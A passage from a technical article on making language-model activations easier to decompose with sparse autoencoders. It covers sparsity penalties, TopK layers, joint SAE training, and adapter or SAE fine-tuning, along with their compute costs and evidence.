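At this rate, the penalty in Cetin and colleagues' model, which raised the loss from 2.255 to 2.297, was equivalent to losing about 30% of the training compute. Model casting with a penalty was equivalent to losing about 12%. If 1 nat of the loss is irreducible, the figures become 26% and 11%. All these figures are approximate because the exponent comes from only two models and the two studies used different data.

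A developer would normally train the SiLU model, and compared with that model, the whole recipe raises the loss by more than the penalty alone does. Switching from SiLU to ReLU and adding the penalty raised the loss from 2.240 to 2.297, equivalent to losing between 34% and 38% of the compute.

The benchmarks are probably too noisy to show a loss equivalent to 30% of the compute. Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model took 2.25 times as much compute as their 1-billion-parameter model, and its average accuracy was 1.8 points higher, so losing 30% of the compute should lower the average by about 0.8 points. With the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher on one benchmark and 1.4 points lower on another. Differences of that size could easily hide a drop of 0.8 points in the average.

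The sparse model's speed partly offsets its drawbacks. With software written to skip zeros, the model trained 11.6% faster than the ordinary ReLU model and processed text about 19% faster once trained.

### Are sparser neurons more readable?

Cetin and colleagues did not score their neurons for interpretability, so the best evidence comes from models that used a hard limit on the number of active neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models in which each feed-forward layer keeps only its $K$ largest activations:

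$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

The models had five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. In the main model, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active on a token.

Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to give automated interpretability scores to 100 neurons in each model. Half of the test texts activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. The average scores were:

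| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Increasing the width alone improved the score by about 0.10, and limiting the number of active neurons added another 0.20. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two models, 0.61 to 0.72 and 0.82 to 0.91, don't overlap. However, they reflect only the choice of neurons, not differences between training runs, because every model used the same random seed. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss.

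Scores like these can be high even for random networks, whose latents often respond to single words. But some of the sparse model's neurons responded to broader ideas, such as the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, and each responded to a recognizable concept. Another weakness of the score is that the test favored texts that activated the neuron strongly, so a neuron with one strong meaning and several weak ones could score well.

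This model's TopK limit remains after training, so the limit is a change of architecture, like the softmax linear units that Anthropic researchers proposed earlier. A penalty still lets the model use hundreds of neurons on a difficult token. A penalty might also make neurons more readable, but these scores don't show that it does.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) also used hard selection, but only during training. The method adds small gates that choose the $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units for each input. The model makes one prediction with all its units and another with only the selected ones, and training lowers the sum of the two losses. Removing the gates after training leaves a standard transformer.

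They tested the method on TinyStories models with about 3 million parameters. Explanations of single neurons scored 0.46 on average in one self-ablated model, compared with 0.41 in the ordinary model. This score is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those that a language model predicts from a description of the neuron. The self-ablated models also needed fewer connections to identify who receives an object in sentences such as "Mary gave a book to John". The best ones needed 30 connections, compared with 79 for the ordinary model.

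Overall sparsity seemed to fall. Ferrao and colleagues measured it with the L1 norm, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. They conclude that specialized neurons matter more for interpretability than overall sparsity. The evidence for that is weak because an L1 norm can rise when the values get larger, even if no more of them are nonzero. Their paper also describes the norm as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another. Still, a real fall in sparsity would not be surprising, because nothing in the training discourages the full model from using many neurons at once.

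The method raised perplexity considerably, from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase in loss of 0.12 to 0.20 nats. Cetin and colleagues' penalty raised loss by 0.042 nats in a much larger model.

### Why cross-entropy can favor polysemantic neurons

Anthropic researchers tried to make neurons interpretable through sparsity before turning to SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but many neurons still responded to several unrelated features, which they attributed to the cross-entropy loss.

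The example has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and it must predict the next token from the neuron's state alone.

Suppose the neuron responds only to A. When it is on, the next token is certain to be A's and the loss is zero. When it is off, which happens three quarters of the time, three tokens are equally likely and the loss is $\ln 3$. The average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.824$ nats. If the neuron responds to both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though a network with a single binary neuron has no overlapping directions.

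The last column below shows what would happen if the model were trained on squared error instead, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three.

| The neuron responds to | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.824 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The monosemantic neuron and the polysemantic one have the same squared error. Bricken and colleagues point out that losses of this kind need not favor polysemantic neurons, and may even favor monosemantic ones. SAEs are trained on squared error, so they may avoid the pressure toward polysemantic neurons even though the language model cannot.

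The example extends to any number of equally common features. If the neuron is on for a fraction $p$ of inputs, it lowers the cross-entropy by

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. A neuron that responds to one feature in a thousand therefore lowers the loss by only 0.0079 nats. If it responds to ten such features, it lowers the loss by 0.056 nats, about seven times as much. Since many features of language are rare, the incentive to combine them could be strong.

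An L1 penalty can change the outcome, because it adds to the loss for each activation. Suppose it adds $c$ nats whenever the neuron is on. The neuron for A is on a quarter of the time, so its total loss is $0.824 + 0.25c$. The neuron for A and B is on half the time, so its total loss is $0.693 + 0.5c$. When $c$ is between about 0.52 and 2.25, the monosemantic neuron is best, so the penalty produces a readable neuron, but the model predicts less well than it could. Above about 2.25, the best neuron never switches on. Requiring exactly one neuron to be active has no such effect, because the number of activations is then the same however the features are divided.

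Neuron activations vary in size, so a model can also avoid some of the penalty by rescaling them, although weight decay limits this.

The argument also depends on having more features than neurons. With four neurons, each of the four features could have its own neuron, and the loss would be zero. This may be why the neurons in the TopK model were fairly readable even though it was trained on cross-entropy. It had 8,192 neurons in each layer and only simple stories to predict, so sharing neurons had less benefit. A model trained on ordinary web text has many more features to represent, so the same width might not be enough.

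### Does a newly fitted dictionary improve?

A model can have readable neurons or a better dictionary without having both. For example, an SAE fitted to the neurons of one of Cetin and colleagues' sparse layers could copy them, using one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. It would reconstruct the layer perfectly with an average of 29 active latents, compared with 911 in the unpenalized model.

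The loss gap at a given L0 would therefore shrink greatly, even if every neuron responded to several unrelated features, so an SAE fitted to the penalized neurons is a poor test. Fitting it to the layer's output is better, because the output mixes the neurons together and the SAE has to separate them again.

Of the researchers discussed here, only Ferrao and colleagues fitted new SAEs to both an ordinary language model and a sparsified one. They used the output of the seventh of eight feed-forward layers and gave each SAE 16 times as many latents as the layer's output has dimensions. They tried eight versions of their method, with different values of $k$ and two ways of choosing units. The SAEs for all eight used fewer latents than the SAE for the ordinary model and preserved predictions slightly better:

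| Model | L0 | Predictions preserved (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.22 | 0.63 | 5.73 |
| Self-ablated, lowest L0 | 4.01 | 0.65 | 6.58 |
| Self-ablated, best preserved | 5.00 | 0.72 | 6.47 |

The SAE settings corrected for activation size, so a change in scale is unlikely to explain the difference. The self-ablated models' worse predictions might explain it, but there is no comparison with an ordinary model trained on less data to reach the same perplexity of about 6.5. The score for how well predictions are preserved also seems to be loss recovered, which is misleading for comparing models. The result is promising, but it comes from one SAE setting and one random seed, and could have a cause other than easier decomposition.

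The TopK model's true directions are known, which allows a different test. Each layer's output is exactly a sum of at most eight neuron directions, chosen from 8,192, in 256 dimensions. By the earlier formula for random directions, recovery typically fails only when more than about 37 are active, so a method that knows the directions should easily recover eight.

An SAE has to learn the neurons' directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained one with 8,192 latents, eight active at a time, on the output of a middle layer, and it mostly failed to learn them. Its normalized reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest direction in the dictionary was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other kinds of SAE and other sparsity levels did no better than 0.469.

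A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of from the output itself, reached 0.709. The input contains information about why each neuron became active, and this seems to help identify the neurons. Someone who has trained a sparse model might therefore gain more from a transcoder than from an SAE.

The test shows that an SAE can fail to find a layer's sparse directions even when the sparsity is exact and few enough directions are active. It does not show whether SAEs do better on sparse models than on dense ones, because a dense layer has no comparable set of sparse directions to recover.

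### Sparse neurons and the residual stream

Researchers often fit SAEs to the residual stream, while the penalty acts on neurons in feed-forward layers. Each active neuron adds one direction to the stream, scaled by its activation, but the stream also contains the token embeddings and the outputs of earlier attention and feed-forward layers.

In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 29 neurons are active in each of the 28 layers. After the last layer, active neurons have added about 812 directions, out of roughly 158,000, to the 2,048-dimensional stream. Without the penalty, the total would be about 25,500. If the directions were random, recovery would typically start to fail at about 236 active ones.

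The penalty therefore brings the stream much closer to what an SAE could separate, but on this estimate only about the first ten layers stay within the limit. The true number of features may be lower, because several neurons can jointly represent one feature and later layers can cancel what earlier ones wrote. It may also be higher, because attention layers add features too, and the penalty doesn't limit those.

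Each pair of Cetin and colleagues' models differs only in the penalty, so the models are well suited to a direct test. Training new SAEs on the output of one feed-forward layer and on the residual stream just after it would show whether any benefit carries over. The unpenalized model would need to be trained on less data to match the penalized model's loss of 2.297.

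## Training a sparse autoencoder together with the model

An L1 penalty on neurons affects the residual stream only indirectly. A more direct approach is to attach SAEs to the residual stream while the model trains and add their loss to the model's. Peter Lai and Stefan Heimersheim tried this on a very small language model in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*.

### The algorithm

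They put an SAE before and after every transformer block. Their model has four blocks, so it had five SAEs, one on the embeddings and one on the output of each block. A training step works like this:

1. The model reads a batch of text as usual, and each SAE receives a copy of the residual stream at its position.
2. Each SAE encodes and reconstructs its copy. The model continues with the original activations, so the reconstructions don't affect its predictions.
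3. The SAE losses join the cross-entropy in a single total, and one backward pass updates the model and the SAEs together.

With $X_i$ for the activations at position $i$ and $L$ for the number of positions, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left[\lambda_i\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct},i}}{\lVert X_i\rVert} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity},i}\right].$$

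In ordinary SAE training, gradients stop at the SAE. In joint training, they continue back through the activations into every earlier part of the model. Gradients from the SAE after the second block, for example, update the embeddings and the first two blocks but not the last two. All five SAEs therefore influence the embeddings, but only one influences the fourth block. The cross-entropy loss trains only the model, because the prediction doesn't use the SAEs' outputs.

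Discarding the SAEs after training, as Lai and Heimersheim did, leaves a standard GPT-2 with different weights.

### What the loss does to a feature

The effect on the model is easiest to see with a single active feature. Suppose it has strength $f$ along a direction of length one, and the SAE has a latent with exactly that direction. Leave out the division by the norm for now. The best activation $z$ for the latent minimizes

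$$(f - z)^2 + \alpha z ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the sparsity coefficient. If $f$ is larger than $\alpha/2$, the answer is $z = f - \alpha/2$, and the loss that remains is $\alpha f - \alpha^2/4$. If $f$ is smaller than that, the latent stays off and the loss is $f^2$. A feature with no latent in the dictionary costs $f^2$ at any strength.

The slope of the loss shows how hard training pushes the model to weaken the feature. It is $\alpha$ for a strong feature that the dictionary contains, and $2f$ for one that it lacks. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $f = 1$:

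| | Loss | Push towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in the dictionary | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Feature missing from the dictionary | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The SAE loss pushes every feature towards zero, but it pushes this feature ten times harder if the dictionary lacks it. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this push when the feature helps with prediction. Small components that no latent matches and the model hardly uses should disappear, which makes the activations cleaner. A useful feature that the dictionary lacks can survive if the SAE learns it or the model moves it to a direction the SAE already has.

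Each time a feature appears, having a latent for it reduces the SAE's loss by $(f - \alpha/2)^2$. An SAE with too few latents will therefore tend to use them for features that appear often, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. In the example, a feature without a latent has to improve the prediction about five times as much per appearance for training to keep it at the same strength.

The formula also shows that the latent's activation is $\alpha/2$ too low because of the shrinkage that an L1 term causes in any SAE. The model weakens the feature because the sparsity term grows with $f$, not because of the shrinkage, whose size doesn't depend on $f$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how active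 they are.

### The shrinkage loophole

A model can also lower the SAE loss by shrinking all its activations, and GPT-2 can do this with almost no effect on its predictions. Each block first applies layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If training halves the embeddings and everything the blocks add to the stream, the blocks still receive the same normalized inputs. GPT-2 also uses its embedding matrix to compute its output scores, but the final normalization has an adjustable gain that can double to compensate. The squared reconstruction error falls to a quarter, even though the activations are no easier to decompose.

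Lai and Heimersheim divided the reconstruction loss by the length of the activations to prevent this. How well that works depends on whether the error is squared. They took their loss terms from Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity*, which uses squared error. If the activations become $c$ times as large, and the SAE adjusts its latents and reconstructions to match, the possible terms change as follows:

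| Term | Becomes larger by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Squared error | $c^2$ |
| Squared error divided by the norm | $c$ |
| Squared error divided by the squared norm | 1 |
| Unsquared error divided by the norm | 1 |
| L1 sparsity term | $c$ |
| L1 sparsity term divided by the norm | 1 |

With squared error, the division reduces the incentive to shrink the activations but doesn't remove it. For example, suppose the activations have length 10, the squared error is 20, the sparsity term is 3, and $\lambda_i$ is 1. Without the division, the regularizer is 23, and halving the activations lowers it to 6.5. With the division, it is 5, and halving them lowers it to 2.5. If the error is not squared, shrinking the activations no longer lowers the reconstruction term, but it still lowers the sparsity term, because the formula doesn't scale that term.

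As a useful side effect, the division makes both terms change by the same factor when the activations are rescaled, so the activations' scale no longer affects the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

Dividing the squared error by the squared norm of the activations, and the sparsity term by the norm, stops the model from lowering the loss just by shrinking its activations. Dividing the activations by their norm before they enter the SAE has the same effect. The gradient also has to pass through the norm. If the code treats the norm as a constant in the backward pass, each step still pushes the activations to shrink, even though shrinking them doesn't lower the loss.

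Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained their SAEs with a reconstruction loss that has neither problem:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

The error is not squared, so shrinking the activations leaves the ratio unchanged, and a TopK encoder makes an L1 term unnecessary.

Scale also determines which layers the regularizer affects most. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the typical length of residual stream activations differs between layers in GPT-2 small, with similar differences in Llama 2 and Gemma. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, the same relative error gives a squared error 100 times as large, or ten times as large if the squared error is divided once by the norm. Unless $\lambda_i$ corrects for this, the regularizer mainly affects the layers with long activations.

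The loophole probably didn't produce the improvement that Lai and Heimersheim found. They fitted new SAEs at many levels of sparsity and measured the effect on the model's predictions. If the activations had only shrunk, the tradeoff between sparsity and that effect should have been about the same as for an ordinary model. Shrinkage more likely wasted part of the regularizer's effect.

### The Shakespeare experiment

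The model was a four-layer GPT-2 with a width of 64 that predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. During training, the SAEs had a target L0 of about 10. Lai and Heimersheim then fitted new SAEs to regularized and ordinary models at a range of sparsity levels and plotted the loss gap against L0. The curves average results from ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs.

At an L0 of about 50, the regularized models had a smaller loss gap at all five positions. The gain was least consistent after the third block, where regularization usually helped but occasionally made the new SAE worse. The researchers also replaced the activations at all five positions at once with SAE reconstructions, so that errors from one SAE affected the input to the next. The regularized models did better on this test for the same total number of active latents. This result matters for researchers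 who trace how latents in one layer influence latents in another.

The regularized models even had a slightly lower cross-entropy than the ordinary ones after the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that the SAE terms reduced overfitting. The models trained on the collected works of Shakespeare, a small dataset, and passed over it several times. A large language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so it has less overfitting to prevent, and the regularizer would be more likely to raise its loss. Lai and Heimersheim chose large coefficients to make the effect easy to see and didn't test smaller ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the benefit varies with any increase in loss.

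Overfitting could also explain part of the smaller loss gap. An overfitted model has memorized details of its training text, and these may take up room in the activations that an SAE has to reconstruct. Dropout or a shorter training run might remove these details just as effectively as the regularization. A useful control would be an ordinary model trained in one of these ways to the same cross-entropy as the regularized one. The small difference in cross-entropy should, if anything, widen the regularized models' loss gap, so it is not a problem in itself.

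The L0 of 50 is a bigger concern because it is so close to the stream's 64 dimensions that an SAE could reconstruct much of the stream without any sparse structure. With 512 random directions in 64 dimensions, typical recovery starts to fail at about 15 active features. Results near the training target of 10 are therefore better evidence than the comparison at 50.

Better SAEs can already do well at that level on a model of this size. In *Proof-of-Concept Debugger for a Small LLM*, Lai and his collaborators trained JumpReLU SAEs on a 216,000-parameter GPT-2 with the same depth and width, also trained on Shakespeare. They trained the SAEs end to end, to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. At an L0 of about 10, the loss gap was below 0.05 nats at every position. The post doesn't mention an SAE term in the model's training. If an ordinary model can reach a gap this small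 with a better SAE, joint training has little left to improve at this scale. Nobody has published a comparison that tests whether joint training still helps when both models get the better SAE.

The same project also suggests that a small gap does not guarantee readable latents. Most latents in the circuits the team examined seemed to change meaning with activation strength. One latent was strongly active on the line break before a character's name and moderately active on letters inside the name. Another made sense only in combination with a neighbor.

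### What it costs in compute

Lai told a reader that the method takes "quite a bit more" computation. Counting weights gives a rough estimate. In a transformer block of width $d$, attention has four matrices with $d^2$ weights each, and the feed-forward layer has two with $4d^2$ each, which makes $12d^2$ in total. An SAE with eight times as many latents as dimensions has $8d^2$ weights in its encoder and $8d^2$ in its decoder, or $16d^2$ in total. With one SAE per block, training therefore takes about 2.3 times as much compute as training the blocks alone.

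At a width of 64, the four blocks have about 197,000 weights, and five SAEs of this size would have about 328,000. Training them together would take about 2.7 times as much compute as training the blocks alone. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and a width of 768, and about a third of its computation is in the large matrix that produces its output. Adding thirteen SAEs would roughly double its training compute, or multiply it by about five if each SAE had 32 times as many latents as dimensions. These estimates leave out the compute used to compare tokens in the attention layers.

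At the illustrative scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, an ordinary model trained with 2.7 times the compute would have about 5% less reducible loss, or about 0.1 nats less if 2 nats of the loss are reducible. A developer who spent the extra compute on joint training instead would give up this improvement, even if the SAE terms did no direct harm to the model. That is a larger loss difference than the L1 penalty on neurons caused in Cetin and colleagues' model, where it raised the loss by 0.042 nats.

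Much of this compute is avoidable in principle. A training step needs about two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With a TopK encoder, only $k$ latents are active, so the decoder needs only $k$ of its columns and its cost almost disappears. The encoder still has to calculate every latent's value to find the largest, but in the backward pass only the $k$ winners receive a gradient. That leaves the encoder's forward pass, which is a sixth of the original cost. For a model with four blocks and SAEs with eight times as many latents as dimensions, the extra compute would be:

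| Setup | Extra compute |
|---|---|
| Five SAEs, nothing skipped | 167% |
| Five SAEs, decoder skips inactive latents | 83% |
| Five SAEs, encoder also skips them in the backward pass | 28% |
| One SAE, nothing skipped | 33% |
| One SAE, both savings | 6% |

Real savings would be smaller, because graphics processors handle scattered columns less efficiently than whole matrices. TopK would also remove the L1 term and the part of the shrinkage loophole that the term causes. However, the model would then benefit from needing fewer than $k$ latents only through a lower reconstruction error.

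Using fewer SAEs reduces compute proportionally, but the loss from an SAE in the middle of the model doesn't directly train the blocks after it. Layers can also share SAEs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that groups layers with similar activations and trains one SAE for each group. In joint training this would save memory but little compute, since the shared SAE would still process every layer's activations. Applying the SAE loss to a random tenth of the tokens would cut its compute by about 90% and keep SAEs at all five positions, although the gradients would be noisier. Lai and Heimersheim didn't test any of these savings.

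### Later joint training

No one appears to have repeated the Shakespeare result on a larger model. Lai and Huang's *GPT-2 Circuits* (2024) proposes a related way to train more interpretable models with SAEs. In the comments on the regularization post, Lai called fine-tuning with a frozen SAE a more practical approach, but said that a gap remained for methods in which the SAE and the model influence each other and neither is frozen.

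Miller and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 2B partly fills that gap. They started with a pretrained TopK SAE that had 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and tuned it on math problems with an extra penalty on overlap between its dictionary directions. Computing the overlap of every pair would have taken more than two billion inner products per step, so they randomly sampled 1,024 directions at each step. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and trained the encoder together with small adapters in the model's attention layers. Since everything passes through the SAE, the later layers receive only its reconstructions.

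As the penalty increased, the dictionary directions overlapped less, and accuracy on a standard set of school math problems did not change significantly. Miller and colleagues also replaced one latent with another while the model was running. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman instead but still reached the correct answer of 624. They conclude that less overlap makes such edits more precise. All four of their models included an SAE and differed only in the strength of the overlap penalty, so the comparison is evidence for the penalty and not for joint training.

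Two other projects build a sparse code into the model itself. *FactorEngram* (2026) adds a memory that looks up coefficients for short sequences of tokens and uses them to combine directions from a dictionary. The dictionary and the language model train together from the start, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}},$$

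where the first term is the usual next-token loss. This resembles Lai and Heimersheim's objective without the reconstruction term. The dictionary supplies information to the model and does not have to account for the activations that are already there, so its sparsity gives little indication of how well an SAE would fit the rest of the residual stream.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) puts TopK activation functions into selected layers, so that their activations are already sparse and need no separate SAE. When an SAE fitted after training has no latent for a concept, a researcher can't tell whether the SAE missed it or the model never represented it. Sparse layers inside the model remove that ambiguity. Their features also don't vary with an SAE's random seed, but the TopK functions remain in the finished model.

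Lai and Heimersheim expected their method to remain a specialist tool for producing maximally interpretable models because of how much computation it requires. They suggested testing it next on GPT-2 small, and thought this might require fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

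## Fine-tuning a finished model around a dictionary

Training SAEs alongside a model from the start can more than double the compute, but fine-tuning a finished model around an SAE takes only a few million tokens of text. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark kept the SAE fixed and adjusted the model to make better predictions with the SAE in place.

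### The method

1. Start with a trained model and an SAE for one of its layers, and freeze the weights of both.
2. Insert the SAE after that layer, so that later layers receive the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$.
3. Add a low-rank adapter, a small set of new weights, to the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers.
4. Train only the adapters, so that the model with the SAE predicts the same next tokens as the original model without it.

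An adapter turns a frozen matrix $W$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns into

$$W + AB,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. One of the two starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns and a rank of 16, the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 1.6% as many as the matrix itself.

If $y$ is the original model's distribution over the next token, and $\tilde{y}_\Theta$ is the distribution with the SAE and the adapters $\Theta$ in place, training minimizes

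$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{y}_\Theta,\, y).$$

The training loss is the KL divergence between the adapted model's next-token distribution and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical. This loss rewards the adapters only for agreeing with the original model, whereas the usual next-token loss would also reward them for learning new things from the training text.

### What it achieved

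Chen and colleagues tested the method on Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They varied the model size, layer, adapter rank, and SAE width and sparsity. Training on 15 million tokens closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reached a given loss 3 to 20 times faster than end-to-end SAE training, in which the SAE learns from the start to preserve the model's predictions.

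Adapters helped most with seven SAEs inserted into Llama-3.1-8B at once, a setting where errors compound from one SAE to the next. They reduced the loss from 7.83 nats, equivalent to choosing at random among about 2,500 tokens, to 2.78 nats, equivalent to choosing among 16.

With the SAE in place, the adapted Gemma models also scored higher than the unadapted ones on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). Without the SAE, the adapters did little harm overall, although Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score fell from 70.0 to 68.8.

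Adapters trained around an SAE can also change a model substantially, even after the SAE is removed. *Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to improve reasoning. It trained an SAE on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations on question-and-answer data, fine-tuned adapters around the SAE, and then removed the SAE. The model's average score on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 41.2% to 48.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 39.0%. These averages are noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The paper did not test whether the new model was easier to decompose, but the result is a reason to treat an adapted model as a different model from the original.

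### Did the activations become easier to decompose?

For the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs, the whole improvement must come from how later layers handle the reconstructions, because Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after each SAE. The activations entering the SAE were therefore unchanged, and so were its latents, L0 and reconstruction error. A new SAE trained on that layer would be trained on the same activations as the old one.

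*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives a good reason for leaving the earlier layers alone. If an SAE's number of active latents can vary, adapters placed before it can improve the reconstruction just by making more latents active, which the KL divergence doesn't penalize. A TopK SAE prevents this because it always keeps the same number of latents.

Later layers can compensate for a dictionary's errors without any improvement in the dictionary. For example, L1 shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.2$ lowers every active latent by 0.1, so a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9. If the next layer multiplies its weights for that feature by $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, it recovers the correct value. At strength 2, the same adjustment turns the SAE's output of 1.9 into 2.11, which slightly increases the error from 0.10 to 0.11.

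JumpReLU SAEs mostly avoid this kind of shrinkage, so the adapters must have corrected something else. But two results suggest that the correction was similarly simple. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers, so most of the correction doesn't need a long chain of computation. The loss also went up on 37% of tokens, as one would expect from a correction that suits typical inputs and slightly overcorrects others. This is weaker evidence, because a better dictionary could also raise the loss on some tokens. It does mean that the average improvement may not apply to a particular prompt that someone studies with the adapted model.

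With TopK SAEs, Chen and colleagues could adapt every layer, including those before the SAE, so the activations it reads could change, but the latents did not become easier to describe. The automated interpretability score was 0.830 with adaptation and 0.832 without, a much smaller difference than the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary to rule out noise.

### The evidence for a deeper improvement

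Chen and colleagues present three results in favor of their method that go beyond the loss gap.

Some SAEBench scores improved in the TopK experiment. Since the earlier layers had changed too, adaptation may have moved the model's features closer to directions in the dictionary. This is the best evidence that adaptation can affect the activations in a useful way. But the experiment used only the original SAE and never fitted a new one to the adapted model. The features may have moved only to suit that one dictionary, in which case they would be no easier for a new SAE to separate than before.

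Steering also worked better, meaning that changing a latent's activation had more of the intended effect on the model's output. This is useful in practice, but it could happen without any change in the features, because the later layers have learned to work with inputs made entirely of dictionary directions.

The third result is that activations in the layers after the SAE were closer to the original model's with adapters than without them. This counts against the worry that the adapted model reaches the same predictions through different computations. It also fits the idea that later layers correct the errors introduced by the reconstruction, since this would bring the activations back towards their original values.

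So the method makes the model more tolerant of an SAE's errors, but there is little sign that it makes the activations easier to decompose. This tolerance is useful to a researcher who edits latents while the model runs, because the rest of the model needs to work properly on reconstructions. However, a smaller gap of this kind gives no new information about which features the original model uses.

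A proper test of the TopK version would fit new SAEs to both the original model and the model adapted in all layers. If the gap were smaller in the adapted model, the cause would have to be its activations or its later layers, and swapping the later layers between the two models would show which.

### Fine-tuning the SAE instead

One can instead keep the model fixed and fine-tune the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. Karvonen trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual, then added the KL divergence to the loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap, about as much as adapting the model did.

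The two terms of the loss have very different sizes, so Karvonen rescaled the KL divergence at every step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error. If the MSE is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then $\alpha_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 200 and each term contributes 1. The total has the same size as the original reconstruction loss, so the learning rate and sparsity penalty from earlier training still work. The reconstruction error has to stay in the loss. Training on the KL divergence alone preserved predictions equally well but made the reconstructions much less accurate, because many different activations can lead to the same output.

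On Gemma-2-2B, this short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time. It did worse at 20, where training had not converged. The saving can be much larger for bigger models. End-to-end training runs the language model forward twice and backward once at every step, while ordinary SAE training can run the model only up to the layer it needs, collect the activations once and reuse them for several SAEs. In Karvonen's example of six SAEs on a middle layer, end-to-end training needs up to 48 times as much compute for running the language model.

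That changes how impressive the speed of model adaptation looks. It was 3 to 20 times faster than end-to-end SAEs, but those are an expensive baseline, and a short fine-tune of the SAE is also much cheaper than they are. Karvonen compared several methods directly on one TopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active latents:

| What is trained | Reduction in the loss gap |
|---|---|
| The whole SAE | Largest |
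| Adapters in all the model's layers | Slightly smaller |
| Adapters only in layers after the SAE | Much smaller |
| A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights | More than half of the largest |
| A low-rank linear map or small network after the SAE | About 60% of the largest |

When Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then added the linear map or the small network, the second step barely helped. If the methods fixed different problems, using two of them would have closed more of the gap than using one. He concluded that SAEs trained only on reconstruction error share a source of error that is easy to correct. The success of a rank-2 adapter supports this, because such an adapter can change each of the SAE's matrices in only two independent directions.

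If changing a few weights in the SAE removes much of the loss gap that changing the model removes, that part of the gap is weak evidence about the model's features. A study that changes a model to make it easier to decompose should therefore give its baseline SAE this short fine-tune before comparing loss gaps, and count only the improvement that remains.

The weaker result for adapters after the SAE also shows that changes to earlier layers helped. Some of the benefit of adapting all layers may come from activations that fit the dictionary better. But fine-tuning the SAE gave a slightly larger benefit without changing the model, so these changes can't be essential.

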